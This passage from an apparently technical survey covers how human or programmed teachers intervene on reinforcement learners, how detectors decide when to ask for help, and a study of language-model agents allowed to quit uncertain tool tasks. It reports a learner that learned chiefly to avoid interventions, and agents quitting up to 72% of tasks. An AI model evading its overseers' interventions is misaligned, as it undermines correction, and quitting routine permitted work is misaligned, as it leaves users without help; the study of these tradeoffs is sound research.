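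These trials show that both people and trusted programs can protect a learner outside a simulator, but they don't show which approach is safer there. The campus trial did not include a comparison learner with only a cost limit. Including one would have been hard to justify, because it would have had to learn to avoid pedestrians by driving among them.

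## What happens when the teacher is wrong or less able than the learner

Most of the teachers in the driving experiments drove at least as well as the learners they protected, but not every teacher will. A learner that relies on a bad teacher may learn the teacher's mistakes. The rule that keeps it safe may also stop it from driving better than the teacher. How serious these problems are depends on what is wrong with the teacher.

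### Four kinds of fault

Some teachers act unsafely. An instructor who follows other cars too closely passes the habit on to any learner that copies the instructor's driving, and probably won't take over when a learner does the same. Other teachers are safe but perform poorly, like an instructor who stays behind a slow lorry for an hour because overtaking makes him nervous. A teacher may also intervene inconsistently, for example by braking for a cyclist at 40 metres in the morning and at 15 metres in the evening.

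The fourth fault is a mismatch between the teacher's body or knowledge and the learner's. An instructor in a small car can take a bend at 60 km/h, but a learner in a loaded lorry may tip over at that speed. Similarly, an instructor may pull out of a junction because she can see over the hedge, while the learner's camera records only leaves. The recording then makes it look safe to pull out without seeing the road.

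Guarantees for imitation give no protection against an unsafe or mismatched teacher. The bound on a cloned driver's risk, p + Tε, includes the teacher's accident rate, p. If the teacher crashes on one drive in 1,000, no amount of data can bring the bound below that. The bound doesn't apply to the lorry, because it assumes that an action has the same consequences for the teacher and the learner. HACO's bound also grows with the teacher's error rate.

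Real advisers can have several faults at once. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the physical models that firefighters use to predict how a wildfire will spread. These models are often inaccurate, tend to underestimate the spread, and transfer poorly to regions outside North America, but firefighters have few alternatives. The paper proposes one algorithm that learns from such advice and another that measures how useful the advice is. Its proofs concern what the learner eventually converges to, so they don't show that it is safe before then.

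### A safe teacher who won't overtake

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that tries to overtake a slow car when its teacher would stay behind. In EGPO, the teacher blocks any action it would be unlikely to take itself, so the learner never overtakes.

Their own method, TS2C, compares expected results instead of actions. The teacher takes over only if

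V(s) − Q(s) > ε.

V(s) is the expected total reward if the teacher drives from state s onwards. Q(s) is the expected total if the learner chooses the next action and the teacher drives after that. Suppose V is 60, and Q is 59.5 for pulling out to overtake and 20 for swerving towards the barrier. With ε = 1.2, the value in the experiments, the learner may pull out, which lowers the expected total by 0.5, but may not swerve, which lowers it by 40.

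This rule limits how much reward the pair can lose compared with the teacher driving alone. They lose nothing while the teacher drives and at most ε per step while the learner drives, so the discounted total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). The rule doesn't limit how much the learner can gain. But the guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.2, it allows a loss of 120 points, six times the bonus for completing a drive.

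To cover safety as well, the designer can subtract η points from the reward for each crash. The same argument then limits the expected discounted number of crashes during training to

C_T + ε/(η(1 − γ)) + (J − J_T)/η,

where C_T is the number the teacher would have alone, J is the reward that the pair earns and J_T is what the teacher would earn. The last term is the price of surpassing the teacher. If a crash costs 50 points and the pair earns 100 points more than the teacher, the bound allows two extra crashes on top of those in the other terms. The better the learner does, the weaker its safety guarantee becomes.

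TS2C has to estimate V and Q, so the teacher first drives for 50,000 steps, with random noise added to its actions so that the data cover more situations. Ten neural networks then learn to predict the reward, and the teacher also takes over whenever their predictions differ too much.

Xue and colleagues tested this in MetaDrive with strong, medium and weak teachers, all saved from one driving program at different stages of its training. They plotted the results but gave no totals. TS2C's learner converged within 200,000 steps with every teacher and surpassed the weaker ones, while the medium and weak teachers clearly held back EGPO's learner. TS2C also had fewer crashes and lane departures combined during training. EGPO had further trouble with a teacher that rarely varied its actions, because such a teacher tolerated few of the learner's actions.

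The teacher in SRATRL, the lane-changing method of Huang and colleagues, was also safe but performed poorly. In medium traffic, it crashed on 1% of test drives and earned an average reward of 30.4. The learner also crashed on 1% of drives but earned 47.3, with less than half the teacher's safety cost.

Xue and colleagues also offer a proof that guardians like EGPO's limit what the learner can achieve. It bounds the reward earned in training to a range around the teacher's reward. Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound for SRATRL. With their settings of five actions and γ = 0.99, the range excludes nothing unless the teacher accounts for more than 99% of the driving, weighted by how much the two policies differ. The evidence that such a guardian holds the learner back therefore comes from the experiments rather than these theorems.

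### A teacher who notices mistakes but can't correct them

TS2C needs a reward, which many tasks lack. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the timing of the teacher's interventions, because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision doesn't demonstrate good driving, but the moment of braking still shows that something had gone wrong.

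In RLIF, the learner loses 1 point on the step before each intervention and gets 0 on every other step. It stores the teacher's corrections as data but doesn't try to imitate them. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as reference signals that shape each policy update, and likewise doesn't treat them as demonstrations.

Most of the RLIF experiments used simulated teachers with two separate parts. One part chose the corrections, and the other judged when to intervene. If the judge rated the teacher's action clearly above the learner's, the teacher stepped in with a probability of about 95%, and otherwise with a probability of about 5%. The table gives results for the strongest and weakest teachers on three tasks, on a scale where 100 is a very good controller:

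| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| | about 10 | 64 | 29 | 9 |
| Walk on two legs | about 110 | 109 | 54 | 58 |
| | about 20 | 103 | 12 | 12 |
| Hop | about 110 | 109 | 80 | 71 |
| | about 15 | 108 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF can work with an unskilled teacher, but it needs a good judge of when to intervene. In the walking test, a learner scored 103 with a teacher who scored 20, but the judge came from data recorded by a controller that scored about 110. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with a judge based on a controller that scored 10, the learner scored only 34 with the weakest teacher and 79 with the strongest. With random interventions, the learner with the weakest teacher scored 19.

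Besides the weak teacher's help, each learner, including those using DAgger, started with 10 to 50 recorded runs by an expert controller.

Luo and colleagues compare RLIF's learner with two policies, the one behind the teacher's corrections and the one behind the teacher's judgement. They prove that the learner does at least as well as the better of the two, minus a margin. They also prove that the learner is within that margin of both policies, so the two can differ by at most twice the margin. The theorem therefore can't account for a teacher whose corrections come from a policy that scores 20 and whose judgement comes from one that scores 110, unless the margin is very large. The experimental results were much better than the theory predicts.

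RLIF also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. In 20 minutes, the arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it then succeeded in all 20 trials. It also unfolded a piece of cloth in 95% of trials. The arm had little to gain from avoiding the operator in either task, whereas the simulated moon lander described earlier learned to stay away from the ground.

### Interventions at inconsistent times

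If learning depends on when the teacher steps in, inconsistent timing is a serious fault. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency by showing two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions varied by over a third of a second between viewings. For the less consistent one, 13% varied by more than 3.3 seconds.

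With this timing, the same action is penalized only some of the time. A learner that keeps only the average result loses information about the bad cases. GAINS therefore estimates the whole range of results each action might have, discards the most optimistic estimates, and picks the candidate action with the best average over the lower part of the range.

Suppose one action leads to a total reward of 10 half the time and −1 the other half, while another always leads to 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5. But a learner that scores actions by the worse half of their outcomes gives the first −1 and the second 4, so it takes the second.

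In the simulated tests, people decided when to intervene and trained programs supplied the corrections. The learner earned 10 for success and lost 1 for a safety violation or an intervention. GAINS succeeded 94% of the time at pushing three boxes to their targets. Zhang and colleagues report that it led RLIF by 44% and HIL-SERL by 67%. When they removed the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and there were an average of 28 more safety violations in training. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS reached a success rate of over 90% within an hour.

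The comparison has some weaknesses. The experiments didn't vary how inconsistent the operators were, so the results don't show how much of GAINS's lead comes from handling bad timing. GAINS clearly led on two of the four simulated tasks, and on both, the program supplying the corrections had been trained with GAINS. On the two easier tasks, AWAC, which relies heavily on imitating the corrections, did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other comparison methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reliable corrections; a method that ignores a good teacher's actions wastes information.

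Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF the same rewards for success as the other methods. The original version, which lacks these rewards, did equally well for about 3,000 steps on a cabinet-opening task and then got rapidly worse, as the learner mainly tried to avoid interventions.

### Which guarantees let the learner surpass its teacher

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, explain how safety can limit performance. In their method, SAILR, the teacher is a backup policy that has to be safe from the starting state but doesn't have to earn much reward. For each action the learner proposes, the program estimates how much the action would raise the chance of reaching an unsafe state, compared with letting the backup policy act. If the increase is too large, the backup policy takes over, and the learner treats the run as having ended there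 with a penalty of 1.

Once training is over, the learner acts alone. Its probability of reaching an unsafe state is then at most the backup policy's plus a small error e, where e measures how far the learner is from solving its training problem perfectly. Its reward falls short of any better policy's by at most

2P/(1 − γ) + e,

where P is the probability that the backup policy would have overridden the better policy at some point. If γ = 0.99 and no step earns more than 1, the highest possible total is 100. A better policy that the backup would override on one run in ten could then earn up to 20 points more than the learner, apart from e. If the backup would never have interfered with it, the learner can match it, however little the backup policy earns.

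The theorems differ in what they compare the learner with and what they require in return:

| Theorem | The learner's standard | Can it surpass the teacher? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | The teacher | Not guaranteed | A teacher who can recover from the learner's mistakes |
| Plaut and colleagues | The teacher, who may be suboptimal | Not guaranteed | A policy class of limited complexity that includes the teacher's |
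| Kosoy | The best possible policy | Yes | A teacher who never enters a trap and sometimes takes a best action |
| Xue and colleagues | The teacher, minus a margin | Possible but not guaranteed | A reward and accurate estimates of what the teacher would earn |
| Luo and colleagues (RLIF) | The better of the teacher's actions and judgement, minus a margin | Only if the teacher's judgement is better than its actions | Interventions that follow a fixed standard more often than not |
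| Wagener and colleagues | Any chosen policy, minus a loss for overrides | Yes, if the backup would rarely override a better policy | Known unsafe states, a safe backup policy and estimates of its risk |

None of these theorems guarantees safety when the teacher is unsafe in a way that nobody has noticed. SAILR's learner, for example, can be about as unsafe as its backup policy.

### The risk of overruling the teacher

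A learner that may overrule its teacher needs a way to judge whether its own action is good enough. In practice it relies on an estimate of value, either its own or one that a program learns from the teacher's driving. These estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a teacher is most useful.

Errors in the estimates also don't cancel out, because the learner picks the actions that look best. Suppose it considers 20 unfamiliar actions, each truly 1 point worse than the teacher's, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 2.7 points above the value of the teacher's action, so the learner will usually overrule the teacher and take a worse action.

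Zhang and colleagues saw something like this on real robots, which kept returning to bad states despite repeated corrections. They blame overestimated values, which arise partly because the program updates its estimates many times for each new piece of data. More pessimistic estimates help, but on one task the most pessimistic setting had a success rate 10% lower than a moderate one after 4,000 steps.

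TS2C hands control back to the teacher when the outputs of its ten networks differ too much. This safeguard can fail because all ten learn from the same recordings of the teacher's noisy driving, so they can make the same mistake. Xue and colleagues found that using several networks mattered, but changing the threshold for a takeover made little difference.

Supporters of these methods reply that good teachers are expensive and sometimes don't exist. Xue and colleagues point out that Usain Bolt's coach doesn't have to run faster than Bolt. Their results also suggest that obeying a weak teacher isn't especially safe, since EGPO's learners followed their teachers more closely and still had a higher training cost. Wagener and colleagues think it is reasonable to lose some reward in exchange for safety during training, and suggest using the training data to refine the estimates so that the backup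 policy interferes less often.

Measuring results can also reveal a mismatch that comparing actions would miss. If the small-car instructor's policy drives the lorry during a warm-up like TS2C's, the networks can learn that taking the bend at 60 km/h tips the lorry over. However, the lorry has to tip over for them to learn this, either in reality or in a simulator.

The supporters' case is strong when a mistake loses a few points and the learner can start again, as it could in the simulated tests. On a mountain road, a single overestimate may cause a fatal crash. SAILR's division of labour seems better suited to such places, because the learner can overrule the backup policy's choice of route or speed but not its estimate of danger. The teacher's ability still limits the learner, but that limit depends on what the teacher can rescue the learner from, not on what the teacher would choose to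 do. An instructor too nervous to overtake a lorry can still let the learner do so, but only if the instructor could take over in the oncoming lane and get the car safely back.

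## Whether the learner can tell when it needs help, and what the help costs

An instructor can stop an unsafe action only if they are watching when the learner is about to take it. Constant watching takes many hours, as Saunders and colleagues found with Atari games, so many methods let the learner work alone and call for help. These methods depend on a detector, a program that estimates whether the learner can handle the current situation.

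A detector can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second for about 28 hours, or a million in total, with 100 of them in dangerous situations. A detector that recognises 99% of dangerous situations and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones will miss about one danger and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or one every ten seconds. A less sensitive detector would take up less of the teacher's time but miss more dangers.

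### How many questions a guarantee allows

The bound that Plaut and colleagues proved on the number of questions, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for states described by n numbers, lets the share of steps with a question shrink very slowly. Ignoring constants, a million steps give:

| Numbers describing the state | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% |
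| 100 | 930,000 | 93% |

With ten numbers, it would take 10^44 steps to bring the share down to 1%. Plaut and colleagues call their bound "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

The constants weaken the bound further. One of them is the diameter of the set of visited states, raised to the power n. If a state consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, the diameter can be as large as √10, and its tenth power is 100,000. After a million steps, the bound is then far larger than the number of steps, so it doesn't rule out a learner that asks for help at every step.

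These are worst-case upper limits, so a learner may not have to ask this often. The proof allows for states scattered throughout the n-dimensional space, but a real car's measurements are related to each other. For example, engine noise and wheel rotation both rise with speed. If ten measurements vary in only two independent ways, the familiarity check should call the teacher about as often as it would with n = 2. The random questions would not become less frequent unless the designer also lowered their rate, which the algorithm sets in advance from n.

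Plaut and colleagues expect that recordings made beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the learner would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space. The travel-agency learner, which used a different method on a simpler problem, needed only 487 questions in 32,768 steps. But the theorem assumes a perfect measure of familiarity, which practical methods have to estimate.

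### Predicting the learner's mistakes

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second neural network, the detector, to predict when a driving network trained to imitate a teacher would steer differently from that teacher. Steering ranged from −1 to 1, and the teacher took over if the detector predicted a difference of more than 0.05. In their method, SafeDAgger, the teacher labels only the states that the detector flags, whereas in DAgger it labels every state the learner visits.

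The experiments used a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the teacher. The cloned driver did poorly alone but drove perfectly with the detector, which gave the teacher control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly by itself. It also improved much faster than with DAgger, although both methods trained on the same number of labelled examples in each round.

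The test was short, with at most three laps on each of three tracks, and the detector covered only steering. If the learner steered correctly but failed to brake behind a stationary car, its error would count as zero. The detector also took its input from the driving network, which had already reduced the camera image to a set of features. If those features omit an unfamiliar obstacle, the detector may miss it too.

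A human teacher needs some warning before taking over, so Zhang and Cho tried a detector that predicted the error one second ahead, and saw a similar trend. Such a detector can save the teacher time later, but the teacher first has to spend time giving the answers it learns from.

### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several networks on the same recordings and compare their outputs. The outputs are usually similar in situations that the recordings cover well, and differ more elsewhere. In *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), the learner acts only if its networks output nearly the same action and the average of their outputs is close to the teacher's action.

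Menda and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum, running each six-round experiment 30 times. When the learner acted only if its ten networks agreed, the pendulum never left the region from which the teacher could recover. When it acted only if its action was close to the teacher's, there were failures at both thresholds they tried, even though this rule used the teacher's actual answer instead of a prediction. The learner's action was sometimes close to the teacher's by chance in a dangerous, unfamiliar state, so the learner stayed in control.

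Even with no failures in 180 runs, the true failure rate could be nearly 2%, at 95% confidence. The combined rule also saves no teacher time in training, because at every step the teacher must either act or supply an action for comparison. A learner that relied only on disagreement among its networks could wait to call the teacher until it needed help.

Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats familiarity as a sign of safety. This makes sense when a careful teacher keeps well away from danger, because unfamiliar states are then more likely to be dangerous. It doesn't work on a narrow mountain road that the teacher drives every day. The networks were trained on many recordings from that road and give similar outputs, so the learner keeps control of the car even though a small steering error could be fatal.

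### Adding an estimate of risk

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) designed the detector in *ThriftyDAgger* for such places. The robot asks for help if its networks disagree or if it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The designer chooses a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the robot asks when either the disagreement or the estimated risk of failure is higher than in 99% of the states it has visited. The person stays in control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the estimated risk is below the median.

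In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The training columns give averages for successful attempts:

| Method | Takeovers in training | Human actions in training | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | None | None | 24% | Not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
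| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

Even with a person available to help, SafeDAgger failed three times and LazyDAgger, a version of it that switches control less often, failed nine times. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts, but with so few attempts its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. It failed eight times without its test for unfamiliarity and twice without its test for risk, so both tests seem useful.

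ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often but required the most work. The person performed about 42% of the actions in its successful training attempts. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as the time lost in switching plus the length of each takeover. By that measure, training with ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than with SafeDAgger if each switch wastes more than about 8 steps, but less than with LazyDAgger only if each switch wastes more than about 52. The measure leaves out the main burden of HG-DAgger, which requires somebody to watch all the time.

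That burden was visible when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks in 350 steps, while the supervisors found 33 pairs in a card-matching game. With LazyDAgger, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the supervisors found 21 pairs. The robots also completed 5.1 tasks with HG-DAgger, but the supervisors had to watch them and couldn't play. With their attention divided among three robots, people timed their interventions less well than the program did. These robots could wait for help, which a car in the fast lane can't do, and they were idle for an average of 26 steps with ThriftyDAgger.

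A fixed budget also limits how many dangers the detector can catch. Together, the two tests flag at most about 2% of the states the robot has visited. If 5% of those states were dangerous, the robot would handle at least three-fifths of the dangerous ones without help, however accurate its estimates were. It would be safer to set the threshold by the acceptable risk and provide as much help as that requires.

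### A benchmark for handing over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to the teacher, using 19 simulated environments that included mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. The learner first mastered one version of each task without access to the teacher. It then faced a different version, often a harder one, where it could hand over control at any step and take it back later. Its score was its reward minus a penalty for each step on which the teacher acted, combined over several penalty sizes.

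No method came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of the learner's confidence in its action did significantly better than a dedicated detector of unfamiliar inputs in ten environments. Danesh and colleagues also trained a controller with access to the teacher and the test environments, which the other methods didn't have. Its results showed substantial room for improvement in ten environments.

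In 15 environments, such controllers did better when they were given the raw observations than when they were given only the learner's internal features or action probabilities. A network trained only to do a task apparently contains little usable information about when it will fail. This casts doubt on detectors like SafeDAgger's, which rely on the learner's features.

The benchmark measures average reward, which favours asking for help at random more than a safety test would. A learner that asks at random on 10% of steps will face a trap without help nine times out of ten. Asking at random therefore can't replace a good detector where one mistake is fatal, but its success on the benchmark shows that some current detectors add little.

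Choosing a detector's threshold can itself take up the teacher's time. Danesh and colleagues avoided this by tuning with an undertrained learner in place of the learner and the fully trained learner in place of the teacher. Methods tuned this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments. The researchers had excluded environments where they couldn't make this setup similar enough to the real test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

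The learner can also reuse the teacher's earlier answers. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, İlhan and colleagues (2022) tested this on five Atari games and limited how many questions the learner could ask. The learner asked when its own value estimates were uncertain. After using up its questions, it consulted a model of the teacher's answers whenever that model's uncertainty was low. To the researchers' surprise, this worked no better than an earlier method that relied only on the model's uncertainty.

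### Replacing the person who intervenes

In some recent robot systems, a program does most of the intervening. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, which bases its interventions on a single demonstration. If the robot strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the program guides it back. If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The program stops intervening once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions.

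Real robots trained with AutoSERL on six tasks, such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon, succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each. Training took 154 minutes in total, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL, which needs a person to make the corrections. A version without interventions, trained for the same time with 20 demonstrations, never succeeded on four of the tasks. People still had to record AutoSERL's demonstration, choose its recovery points and supply success labels.

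A detector that checks only the robot's position can miss other failures. In a later test in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a robot closed its gripper without grasping a ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path, and the arm then moved to the destination without the ring.

UniIntervene++ learns which of three controllers should act: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers towards a successful demonstration, or a task-specific program that locates objects and plans how to grip and move them. It learns from the reward that follows each choice, minus a penalty for using help. It also makes the robot work unassisted sometimes, because reliable help could otherwise make the robot's progress hard to detect.

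The table gives averages for five real tasks:

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene, which learns to intervene beforehand | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

On one task, moving a ring, the robot's own policy was in control 36% of the time at first and 91% by the end. The 0.77% figure counts only the time a person was in control, which is 28 seconds in an hour of training. It leaves out the help from programs, which provided nearly all of the help that was active on 56% of training steps. A person also had to be ready to take over, mainly early in training when the robot entered unsafe states, and may have to watch for much longer than 28 seconds an hour.

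Somebody also had to supply the task-specific program. Lin and colleagues tried removing it on two tasks, and the success rate fell to zero on both. The timing of the help mattered less than its quality on these tasks, since choosing among the controllers at random, with fixed probabilities, still gave success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the full system.

### Language-model agents that stop when unsure

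A language model that acts through software tools also has to recognise when it knows too little. If a user asks it to give Alice Smith access to the front door and the address book lists two people with that name, a guess may let in a stranger. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents become safer when their instructions let them quit and explain why.

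The study tested 12 models, counting one twice because it ran with and without extended reasoning, on 144 tasks from the ToolEmu test. The requests are harmless but leave out something important. One language model simulates the tools and tries to create situations in which the agent will fail, and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Merely telling the agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average and hardly changed helpfulness. A stricter instruction told them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. It raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect varied widely:

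| Model | Safety before and after | Helpfulness before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 combines two groups with different results. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, became slightly more helpful but gained only about 0.15 in safety, and most of them rarely quit. Telling an agent to stop when unsure does little if it doesn't recognise its uncertainty or doesn't follow the instruction.

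Quitting also did little to reduce helpfulness because the tasks were so difficult. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, scored only 1.05 out of 3 for helpfulness before it could quit. When it could, it quit 104 of the 144 tasks (72%). An agent that quit clear, routine requests at that rate would be nearly useless, but the experiment included no such requests, so it doesn't show how often agents would quit them. It also didn't count the time users would lose when an agent handed tasks back.

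GPT-5 came close to Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score while quitting a sixth as often and being much more helpful than Claude. It was already the safest model before it had permission to quit, which suggests that a more capable agent can avoid many dangers without handing the task back. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may quit at quite different rates.

Quitting is safe only if the task can safely be left unfinished at that point. An agent can stop without harm before it opens the door to a house, but if it stops after switching off the alarm and before locking up, it leaves the house exposed. To avoid this, it would have to recognise the problem before starting or know how to undo what it has done.
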